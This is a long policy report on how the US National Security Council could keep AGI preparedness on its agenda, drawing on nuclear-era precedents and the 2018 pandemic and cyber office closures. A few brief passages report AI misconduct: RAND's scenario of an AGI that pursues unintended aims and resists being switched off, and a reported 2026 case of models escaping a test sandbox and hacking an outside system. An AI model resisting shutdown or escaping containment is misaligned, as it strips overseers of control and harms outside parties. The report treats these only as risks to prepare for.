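# AGI preparedness as a standing goal of a national security council: institutional options and precedents

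## What a national security council does and what a standing goal would require

A national security council is a committee in which a head of government and a few senior ministers coordinate foreign, defence and domestic security policy. A permanent staff prepares its papers, calls its meetings and checks whether departments carry out its decisions. The United States has had one since 1947, and many other countries have one too.

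A national security council spends most of its time on wars, crises and disputes between departments. Preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, is a more unusual task because experts disagree by a decade or more about when such systems will arrive, and the work has to continue while other matters look more pressing. Some policy researchers still want the US council to take it on. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the council's staff co-lead a permanent working group on AI risks. Whether a council could keep AGI preparedness on its agenda depends on how items get there and who can remove them.

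### How the American council works

Congress created the National Security Council in the National Security Act of 1947. Its purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*, was to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy and to get the armed services and the civilian departments to cooperate. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, still makes the council an advisory body. The council weighs U.S. commitments and risks against U.S. military power and recommends policy on matters that several departments share, but the president makes the decisions and the departments carry them out.

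Seven people sit on the council by law: the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the director of the White House pandemic office, whom Congress added in 2022. The president can name others. On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, his administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) added the attorney general, the secretary of the interior, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. The secretary of commerce is on neither list, which is an awkward gap for AGI because the Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced AI models. Under the memorandum, the commerce secretary attends a meeting only if the national security adviser asks.

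Issues pass through up to three levels of committee before they reach the council. Policy coordination committees, which bring together assistant secretaries from the departments concerned and are chaired by a member of the council staff, write the first options papers. The Deputies Committee, which consists mostly of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that a paper is ready for decision and later monitors what the departments do about it. The cabinet secretaries meet as the Principals Committee, chaired by the national security adviser and normally without the president. They can settle a matter themselves only if every voting member present supports the same option or abstains. If one formally objects, the matter goes to the full council, where the president presides.

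The staff does the work between meetings. Congress gave it a civilian executive secretary and capped it at 200 professional members, not counting support posts. Its directorates each cover a region or a subject. In practice, the staff answers to the national security adviser, a post created by presidents rather than by Congress.

The president can change much of this. In May 2025, White House officials quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said that the bottom-up ladder was "going away" and that the staff of about 350 would shrink by about half. Slattery and Holland, reporting the same cuts for Reuters, expected authority to move to the State and Defense Departments. A year later, most of the staff had no part in key decisions, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026). The same story mentioned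 that the council might recover, since Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting adviser, was moving his own aides into senior council posts. Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* that Trump formally named him adviser that September. If an AGI goal had existed only as a low-level committee, it could have disappeared in those months without anyone deciding against it.

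Cabinet systems organize the same functions differently. Britain's council is a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, who shares responsibility with the other ministers for the government's decisions. Its conclusions therefore carry more weight with departments than advice to a president does. Career civil servants make up much of the secretariat, and they tend to stay when the government changes. But the prime minister can reshape or drop a cabinet committee without asking Parliament. Japan, like the United States, has established its council by law.

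### How a subject reaches the agenda

Only the president can insist on a discussion in the US council. Any voting member may propose an item, but the national security adviser decides whether to put it on the agenda. The chairs of the Principals and Deputies Committees have the same discretion over their own agendas. A subject reaches these agendas in one of four ways.

A crisis gets onto the council's agenda without a sponsor, and so does a subject that interests the leader. In May 2025 Trump announced that he wanted to end sanctions on Syria, and the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury then told their deputies to carry it out. An official described this to Axios as "complete reverse workflow". This method is fast, but the subject stays on the agenda only while the leader is paying attention to it.

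Scheduled review is slower and in principle more durable. Under the Trump administration memorandum, the Deputies Committee must conduct periodic reviews of major national security initiatives. But the memorandum sets no interval and lists no subjects, so the chair can leave an initiative unreviewed indefinitely without breaking a rule.

The last way to put a goal on the council's agenda is to create a legal duty. Congress did this in 2018, when it gave the president 180 days to designate a council employee to coordinate the response to hostile foreign influence campaigns. That employee, or a stand-in, must brief eight congressional committees at least twice a year. A much weaker clause in the same section of the U.S. Code expresses only the "sense of Congress" that the staff should include a special adviser on religious freedom, so a president is free to ignore it. A seat on the council,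 such as the pandemic director's, falls somewhere in between, because it lets an official attend meetings but leaves the national security adviser in control of the agenda.

### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed legal definition, and informal definitions differ a good deal. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described it as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records several more definitions from speakers at a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025. One defined AGI as general cognitive labour that an owner can scale up by adding computing power. Another stressed strategic effects and spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent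 fog. A third described a system able to "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term", although the company's stated mission is to build AGI that benefits everyone.

The loose definition of AGI does the most harm when a council tries to agree on a trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges it to meet or act. If the trigger is simply "AGI", a department that would lose if the council acted can argue that AGI has not arrived, and one objection is enough to keep the Principals Committee from deciding. Different definitions would also be met at different times. A system that greatly accelerates AI research could exist well before one that outperforms experts in every profession, and a council waiting for the second might miss the months in which it still had options.

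Congress avoided this difficulty with foreign influence by defining the campaigns in the same section that created the coordinator. The roundtable's participants wanted something similar for AI, with thresholds based on what a system can do, such as automating much of research and development, working unsupervised over long periods, or contributing substantially to military decisions. These thresholds are better than the term "AGI" alone, but each still needs a number before it can serve as a trigger, such as the share of research automated or the number of days a system works unsupervised.

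### RAND's five problems

Mitre directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a US research organisation, and his testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. They sort the dangers of AGI into five "hard national security problems", a fair list of what a council would prepare for.

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
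- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might alter the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it. It could change whether hiding beats finding, whether precision beats mass, and whether central command beats dispersed command. Mitre argues from military history that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Knowing how is not the same as building one, as Mitre grants, but AI agents that carry out tasks themselves narrow the difference.
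- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, pursue aims its makers did not intend, and resist attempts to switch it off.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict. What governments believe about a rival's progress could matter as much as the real state of the technology, and a mistaken belief could prompt a pre-emptive attack.

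When Mitre testified in March 2025, an AI that could "break out of the box" was a thought experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into an outside system. CNAS researchers describe this as the first publicly known case. The incident was far less serious than the loss of control Mitre describes, but it makes the problem harder to dismiss.

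The five problems would reach a council by different routes. An escaped system or a crippling cyberattack would arrive as a crisis, and no adviser would keep it off the agenda. Systemic shifts cause no such crisis, so a council could go years without discussing them and notice only when a rival's forces had changed. Instability is also difficult, because the useful time to discuss what Beijing believes about American laboratories is before anything has happened. No single department covers all five problems, which is the main argument for giving the subject to a council.

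### How short the time may be

One of the most urgent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on November 10 that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, that a company forced to choose would rely on AI with no human researchers rather than on the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

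The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

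The size of the surprise is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to be wary of the model, which had just missed badly. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations for the miss without settling on one. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and it concerns a single company. Still, the date does not depend on one method. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the group's full model, once adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

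Others expect AGI much later. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, put it "perhaps 10 or 20 years from now", and the Federation of American Scientists notes that others think the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Marcus wrote before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, but some people who have considered that evidence still expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's report, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and devotes a section to the many sceptics.

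A council can act sensibly without deciding who is right. If the AI Futures Project is right, an annual review that began in early 2027 might take place only once before the event, so reviews would have to be at least quarterly. If Marcus is right, the subject has to survive several presidents and at least as many staff reorganisations, so the arrangement cannot depend on one leader's interest.

### Four tasks

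For a government, AGI preparedness means knowing the state of the technology, planning for contingencies, keeping powers and people ready, and rehearsing. CNAS has a similar breakdown of situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response.

Knowing the state of the technology is hard because the people who understand it best work for a few companies. Mitre says in a video recorded with his testimony that government developed some earlier strategic technologies but is not developing this one, so it has to find out how far the technology has advanced. CNAS doubts that the companies will keep sharing information voluntarily as they come to have more to lose by being open. It wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and protect whistleblowers.

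Contingency planning means deciding in advance what the government would do in particular cases. Mitre mentions a loss of control over AI and a technological surprise that puts China ahead. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists found that the United States had no robust plans of this kind for future AI systems.

A plan is of little use unless officials have the legal power to carry it out and someone on duty can understand a technical evaluation. On legal powers, CNAS recommends that the White House science office work with CAISI to design a system of compulsory testing and information-sharing, to be used only if voluntary arrangements fail. Getting qualified staff in place depends on hiring, security clearances and pay, and takes longer than issuing a memorandum.

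RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, already offer a model for rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Because such an exercise trains the people who attend it, preparing a council would require the real deputies or principals to take part. Someone would also have to rewrite the plans afterwards.

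### The test of a standing goal

A standing goal stays on the agenda when no crisis puts it there. Four questions show whether a government has one:

1. Is there an owner, a named official whose job includes the goal?
2. Is there a review cycle, with dates that do not depend on events?
3. Is there a required product, such as an assessment, a tested plan or a briefing?
4. Is there a consequence if the owner misses the review or fails to deliver the product?

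The fourth is the one governments most easily leave out, since a missed review of a disaster that has not happened embarrasses nobody.

The law on the foreign-influence coordinator imposes one of the stronger duties that Congress has placed on the council's staff, yet it meets only three of the test's four parts, one of them weakly. The U.S. Code supplies an owner, a cycle of at least two briefings a year and a product, the briefing itself. But the briefing only has to cover the coordinator's "responsibilities and activities", so a coordinator could deliver it on time every year while the council itself never discussed the threat. The section also sets no penalty for a missed briefing, so Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of funding.

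Several familiar arrangements resemble standing goals but do not meet the test. A one-off strategy produces a document but usually sets no date for revisiting it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set an ambitious agenda, but CNAS judged it a high-level blueprint that left open who would carry it out and under what authority. A task force has an owner and a deadline, but its members return to their old jobs once they have reported. That design is sensible for a problem with an end, but AGI preparedness has no obvious end.

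An agency programme comes closest to a standing goal. CAISI has a director, a budget and regular work, and it could keep testing models through White House reorganisations. But it cannot call the secretaries of state and defense to a meeting, or settle a dispute between them about how to respond to a worrying test result. Without a fixed route to the council, its findings reach the president only if the national security adviser puts them on the agenda.

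## The US council and nuclear weapons, 1949 to 1965

In the autumn of 1949 the National Security Council was two years old, had very few staff, and faced a question about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. Over the next fifteen years it considered that weapon, long-range missiles and the likely results of a nuclear war, at first by improvising and later on a schedule. These cases are the closest American precedents for putting a technology on a council's agenda before the technology exists.

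### Three men and the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American officials then considered a much more powerful weapon they called the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. That November, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the views of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency he chaired. The commissioners estimated that the weapon would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, that it had a better than even chance of working, and that it would take at least three years to develop. They thought the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast. Three of the five commissioners advised against going ahead for the time being. So did the eight scientific advisers who took part, though two of them wanted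 a matching Soviet pledge.

Truman passed the question to a special committee of the council: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes a working group under them that never functioned properly. The commission gave the Pentagon's representatives all its technical data and got almost no military estimates in return. Paul Fine, a commission analyst, calculated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would devastate little more area than fission bombs made from the same materials. The Pentagon's members still said they did not know what military value the weapon would have. By mid-December one of the commission's representatives was asking whether the committee was supposed to decide on developing the bomb or on producing it, and whether a country could develop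 it without going on to produce it.

Secrecy limited who took part in the debate, but it was applied unevenly. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote a critique of the scientific advisers' report. Johnson arranged for their chairman, General Omar Bradley, to present its main points to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose leaders wanted the bomb. But when Lilienthal asked to show the critique to the scientific advisers, Truman ruled that it was confidential advice to the president, so the people who knew most about the physics had no chance to reply.

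There was little argument inside the State Department. Arneson, who served on the working group, recalled that he, Acheson and their two closest colleagues all believed from the start that there was no real choice, although Acheson listened at length to opponents. George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning in 1949, opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Acheson gave the staff work to Paul Nitze instead. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kennan never knew how many fission bombs the country had, and never asked. Without that number, he could hardly judge what a hydrogen bomb would add. The essay describes most of the people helping with the decision as "flying blind".

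The secrecy also failed to keep the debate from the public. A senator mentioned the Super on television on November 1, and by mid-January the debate was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The commissioners had urged Truman to make an early public statement, arguing that a general discussion would give away no secrets and that silence would lead to leaks and conjecture.

On January 31, 1950, the committee held a meeting that Hewlett and Duncan treat as a formality. Johnson persuaded Acheson to delete a clause that would have postponed any decision on production until tests showed whether the bomb was feasible. Lilienthal asked for a prior inquiry into the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction, but Acheson answered that pressure from Congress ruled out delay. The three men then went to the White House and left after about ten minutes. Truman told Lilienthal that a quiet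 examination would have been possible without the senator's remark, but that he now had no choice. In *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press), a biography of Nitze, Truman asks one question, "Can the Russians do it?", and the committee answers yes. The same day, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons".

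The biography concludes that no alternative would have served American interests better, because Soviet scientists were already on their way to a hydrogen bomb. This is a good defence of Truman's decision, but it does little to justify the procedure, which left him to guess at Soviet progress without an agreed view of what the weapon was for.

### NSC 68

Lilienthal got something like the inquiry he wanted, but only after the commitment. In the same decisions, Truman ordered a re-examination of American objectives in peace and war, in light of the bombs the Soviet Union had and might soon have. The council's executive secretary had only a skeletal staff, so the State Department's planners, now under Nitze, wrote the paper that became NSC 68 between February and April. Acheson left the Atomic Energy Commission out, partly because the law required it to keep the congressional committee informed.

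Nitze brought in outside consultants, including the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Some of them said an American build-up might alarm Moscow and make matters worse, but they did not change his mind. He also worked with the armed services to isolate Johnson, who had promised Truman to hold down military spending. According to the Cornell University Press biography, Johnson learned of the draft on the morning of the meeting to discuss it, refused to hear the conclusions, and stormed out.

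Truman received NSC 68 on April 7 and did not adopt it at first. Nitze privately thought the programme would cost about $50 billion a year, but left the figure out because departments would not have agreed to a paper that contained it. The council had had a finished preparedness strategy for more than two months when North Korea invaded the South in June. The invasion led Truman to approve NSC 68, and the defence budget tripled.

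### Eisenhower's machinery

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, put this sort of work on a regular schedule. A Planning Board of senior departmental officials, chaired by the president's special assistant for national security, drafted policy papers and sent them to the council before its meetings. The council debated and amended each draft, and the president approved the result. The Operations Coordinating Board then followed up with the departments. National Security Council records show that the paper NSC 5801/1 went through this process. The council amended it, the president approved it, and it then went to the departments to carry out and to the Operations Coordinating Board to coordinate.

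Long-range missiles show how the council handled a technology that was still years away. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a panel of scientists that reported to Eisenhower on February 14, 1955, and briefed the council on March 17 (National Security Council, 1955). The panel recommended that the council recognise the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, as a national effort of the highest priority. It also found that a shorter-range missile could be ready sooner, and the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* traces the Thor and Jupiter missiles to that conclusion. The departments wrote responses, the council reviewed the recommendations on August 4 (National Security Council, 1955), and the Planning Board had a draft decision on the ICBM by August 30.

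The draft had a gap. Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, told the acting secretary of state that the Pentagon already rated the missile "highest priority", as it reportedly did about 180 other projects. He reported an estimate that cutting through the clearance procedures could save a year or more.

The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for September 8 show how the members fixed the wording. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed adding the words "above all others". Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, preferred the looser text because it left the Pentagon more freedom. The members also argued for much of the meeting over whether the Pentagon should proceed with all "practicable" or "possible" speed. The mathematician John von Neumann, standing in for the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, remarked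 that the people in the room knew what they meant, but the exact words would matter more later. The council finally adopted Stassen's words, with an exception for the president. It kept "practicable", which the treasury secretary favoured because he did not want a crash programme.

Eisenhower approved the decision on September 13, with small changes that appear in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). The council's text made the secretary of defense responsible and required him to promptly report delays and any technical approaches that nobody was exploring. He also had to brief the council at least once a year, normally in December, on what it would take to finish sooner and the arguments for and against trying. The council gave the State Department until December 1 to report on the consequences abroad if the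 Soviet Union demonstrated such a missile first. The Soviet Union did so in August 1957, before any American ICBM had flown its full range.

The reporting duty continued after the meeting. National Security Council minutes show that, at a later session under the same decision, the Pentagon's missile director explained that it was too early to choose between Thor and Jupiter. Eisenhower responded by reminding members what the original directives had required.

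### The critics, and the end of the boards

A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson, who had pressed Eisenhower for a crash missile programme in 1955, examined the system from 1959 to 1961. Critics complained that departments bargained over each paper until all could sign it, by which time it was vague enough to justify almost anything. They also complained that the Operations Coordinating Board could press departments but not command them. John F. Kennedy agreed with the critics. In February 1961 he abolished the coordinating board, let the Planning Board lapse, and relied on McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, and a small staff.

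Officials who had run the system replied that the papers set out disagreements for the president to settle, and that the routine forced departments to think before a crisis. The missile decision partly supports both sides. The draft gave the ICBM a rating that 180 other projects also held, which is the kind of result the critics had in mind. But Stassen and others needed a scheduled meeting and a written draft to notice that the wording was too weak and change it. The special committee of 1949 had no such draft until the day it decided.

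### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which the council set up in 1955, was one part of Eisenhower's system that survived Kennedy's cuts. It estimated the damage that a nuclear war would do to both sides, which is what "net" meant. Officials under Truman, working below the presidential level, had studied mainly the likely effects of an American air offensive and had not estimated what a Soviet attack would do to the United States. The main source on the subcommittee's work is the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), which publishes declassified summaries.

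Its first task was to assess a Soviet attack. From 1956 it also had to examine in detail the American attack on the Soviet bloc. The Center for Public Integrity describes its members as mainly top military and CIA officials. They also included the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of civil defence. A general ran the small staff that did the analysis. The members saw the result before the council did. In 1956 a staff group advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve sending that year's report to the members for their agreement and comments.

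Each study began with an imagined war a few years ahead. The staff decided how it would start, how much warning American forces would get and how many megatons each side would detonate. They then estimated deaths, industrial losses and surviving forces. For its 1963 report, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee gamed a war for every year from 1964 to 1968, with each side in turn striking first. It held the main assumptions constant so that the results were comparable. In the earlier reports the scenarios changed from year to year, so it is risky to infer a trend from their death tolls.

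| Report | War imagined | American deaths | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attacks in 1960 | 46 million to 85 million | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million | Balance of strength favours the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, US forces on alert | 60 million within a year | Soviet losses greater, war not settled |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 million to 71 million | Destruction almost beyond assessment |
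| 1963 | Either side strikes first, 1964 to 1968 | Very high, no figure in the summary | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

The range in the 1957 report was useful to a government deciding what to buy. The lower figure came from a scenario in which American air defences were at a high state of readiness, and the staff recommended better defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. Later reports repeatedly made similar recommendations.

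Presidents did act on some of what they heard. One regular assessment, the 1958 study, changed policy, though hardly towards restraint. In its scenario, American forces struck every city in the Soviet bloc with more than 25,000 people and killed 196 million people within a month. Eisenhower thought any greater destruction would be pointless, and asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack. The subcommittee's staff wrote this second study in such secrecy that most of the regular members never knew about it. It recommended a mixture of military and urban targets, which became the basis of the first unified American nuclear war plan in 1960. The planners also adopted its demand for a 90 per cent chance of damaging each target, which Eisenhower's science adviser considered excessive.

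Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on July 20, 1961, during the Berlin crisis. His remark to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," may have followed that briefing. In September 1963, after the subcommittee found that even striking first would not spare the United States, he concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate, but the war plan kept its option for a pre-emptive strike.

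That was the last annual report. The National Security Archive suggests that policymakers had tired of hearing the same terrible results. They redirected the staff to study how a government might manage a crisis or end a war. A 1964 study of a crisis in Western Europe then concluded that defending the region without nuclear weapons would be harder than Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had been saying, and would probably cost the allies more. Half a century later, James Goodby, who worked on the study, recalled that McNamara became visibly angry during the briefing and proposed the next day that the president abolish the subcommittee. McNamara's memorandum of December 23, 1964, however, does not mention the dispute. In it, he argued that Pentagon offices already did the work better and that the annual studies, valuable in 1958, now contributed little. His criticism of the annual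 studies was reasonable, but they had already stopped. President Lyndon Johnson agreed to the proposal, and the subcommittee was gone by early 1965.

### How these arrangements fare on the four-part test

The three members of the 1949 special committee were responsible for a product, but they had no review cycle and faced no consequence for neglect. Truman could reconvene the committee, and Foster, then acting secretary of defense, later asked for this in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* because the technology had advanced. Without his request, nothing in the arrangement would have brought the members back together. NSC 68 was weaker still, because Truman had no deadline for accepting or rejecting it.

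The missile decision of 1955 meets three parts of the test in a few lines. It made the secretary of defense responsible for the programme, usually scheduled the briefing for December, and specified what the briefing had to contain. It set no penalty, although a secretary who skipped the briefing would have had to explain why to the president and to rival departments. A council could reuse the wording for AGI with few changes, including the request for a report on the consequences abroad if a rival succeeded first. The weakness is that the Pentagon reported on its own programme, and a company or agency building advanced AI would have the same reasons to describe its progress favourably.

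The Net Evaluation Subcommittee addressed that problem by giving the president an assessment from outside the secretary of defense's offices. It had a director, an annual cycle and a report delivered to the president in person, and it kept all three through a change of party in the White House. Like the missile decision, it had no formal penalty for a missed review. It ended because the secretary of defense, whose policy it had called into question, could have it abolished with one memorandum and the president's consent, a vulnerability that the four questions do not cover.

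## Two White House offices closed in 2018: pandemics and cyber

In May 2018, a month after becoming national security adviser, John Bolton merged the National Security Council's pandemic directorate into a larger one and abolished the council's post of cybersecurity coordinator. He did not need Congress's approval, because no law had created either. Congress later created a White House office for each subject, but by mid-2026 the cyber office had a few dozen staff and the pandemic office had one.

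### The pandemic directorate and its playbook

Administrations of both parties tend to create White House health security units after outbreaks and close them between outbreaks. According to PJ Media's *FLASHBACK* (2020), a partisan article that relies on the Washington Post, Barack Obama closed a White House Health and Security Office after taking office in 2009. In response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic, his administration set up the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense on the council's staff. Beth Cameron ran the directorate. Just Security's short biography, *Beth Cameron*, describes a team that worked every day on preventing, detecting and responding to biological crises.

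The council staff also wrote a 69-page manual, which became known as the pandemic playbook, on the first response to dangerous new diseases and biological incidents. For each stage of an outbreak, it listed the questions officials should ask and the agencies that should answer them. Trump's team was briefed on it during his first year in office. Politico reported that the playbook was "thrown onto a shelf", according to an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

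In May 2017 Ron Klain, who had coordinated Obama's response to Ebola, warned that the Trump national security team would one day have to discuss "a catastrophe of historic proportions" with the president in the Oval Office. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) reprints the remark. A year after Klain's warning, Bolton merged the directorate with two others, one for arms control and nonproliferation and one for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The senior director for global health security left, and nobody took over the post.

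In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new strain of flu that spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The department's draft report, dated that October, found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment and medicines. Officials had this list of faults a few months before Covid-19, but no one in the White House had the job of making sure departments fixed them.

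### The dispute over the merger

In March 2020, Cameron and Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate for a year, disagreed in the Washington Post over whether the merger had done harm. Cameron accepted that biological experts still worked in the White House, but wrote that closing the office had "contributed to the federal government's sluggish domestic response". The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office* presents both arguments.

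Morrison called the charge "specious" in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*. He wrote that the council's staff had grown to nearly 400 under Obama, which even members of Obama's administration thought was too large. The three directorates overlapped, he argued, and combining them let specialists in related fields work together. He said the skilled team he inherited drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an order to modernise flu vaccines, and coordinated the American response to an Ebola epidemic in Congo. He added that later staff cuts had not affected biodefense.

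Morrison has the better case on the narrow question of whether the office was dissolved. An Outside the Beltway blogger who had called the change "monumentally stupid" in 2018 read both articles and titled a post *NSC Pandemic Office Wasn't Shuttered, Just Consolidated*. But Morrison's list of achievements does not answer the complaint that no senior official worked solely on pandemics after the change.

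Critics had made that complaint well before Covid-19. When the biodefense strategy came out, a contributor to The Cipher Brief welcomed it but regretted the loss of a directorate devoted solely to health security and biodefense. The administration had also not named a deputy-level White House official to lead on pandemics. Because the strategy relied on the health secretary to lead, the contributor saw no clear way for budget planners to consider the homeland security and national security sides of biodefense together. In November 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended restoring the council post.

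It is much harder to show that the merger made the response to Covid-19 worse. Council staff coordinate departments but do not run laboratories or buy masks. An intact directorate would have had only a few months, and no money of its own, to fix the problems Crimson Contagion had exposed. Trump's team heard about the playbook in 2017, while the directorate still existed, so the merger cannot fully explain why the playbook went unused. Cameron and Morrison had each run the unit they were defending, and Morrison was writing in mid-March, before anyone could judge the response as a whole. The merger probably made pandemics easier to neglect, but we can only guess whether a separate directorate would have changed what the president did in early 2020.

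### The office Congress created

Joe Biden restored the directorate in 2021, and Cameron returned to run it. In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. The office opened in July 2023. According to AABB (2023), an association for blood and cell therapies, it took over the work of the White House teams for Covid-19 and mpox. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general who had been running the council's directorate.

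The law, in the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, contains several remedies for earlier failures. The director gives departments "strategic direction", leads a working group that must meet regularly, and oversees drills. After a drill or a real outbreak, the director must ensure that departments act on the findings as far as feasible, a duty that no White House official had after Crimson Contagion. Every two years, the director must report to the president and two congressional committees on threats and gaps in preparedness.

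This law is stronger than the one on the foreign-influence coordinator when judged by the four questions for a standing goal. It names an owner, sets a cycle and specifies in some detail what the report must contain. Like that law, it sets no consequence if the report is late or the president leaves the office empty.

For about eighteen months the office worked largely as Congress intended. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, recalls that its team of more than 20 led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports a peak of 15 employees in 2024. The higher figure may include people on loan from other agencies, but neither account explains the difference.

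Before he returned to power, Trump told Time that he would probably disband the office, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). He was able to sideline it without repealing the law. The regular meetings at which the office had coordinated agencies on bird flu stopped on January 20, 2025, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. Six employees remained from the Biden administration, and all had left by the end of June.

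Accounts differ on whether the office had a director in those months. Several outlets reported in February 2025 that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, and STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* describes infectious disease specialists' relief at the choice. NOTUS also calls him the office's head. The office's former leader writes in Think Global Health that Parker was never appointed to the post and instead ran the council's own biosecurity directorate. This account is more specific and probably right. Parker resigned in July, which left both units empty.

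The administration's defence resembles Morrison's. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* accepts part of this. It warns against treating every reorganisation as a decline, and points out that a separate pandemic office had split the subject from the rest of biodefense, which National Security Council staff handled. But as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and under Trump there were times when no official worked exclusively on it. Bolton had at least moved the specialists into the merged directorate in 2018, whereas most of the biological security staff left in 2025.

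Their absence affected the administration's own policies. In 2025 Trump ordered a moratorium on research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave the White House science office 90 to 180 days to issue new guidelines. More than a year later it had not finished them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept changing. The pandemic office had written a new playbook, which its staff handed to the council as they left. Another former official believed the administration had consulted the playbook but did not know how closely anyone was following it.

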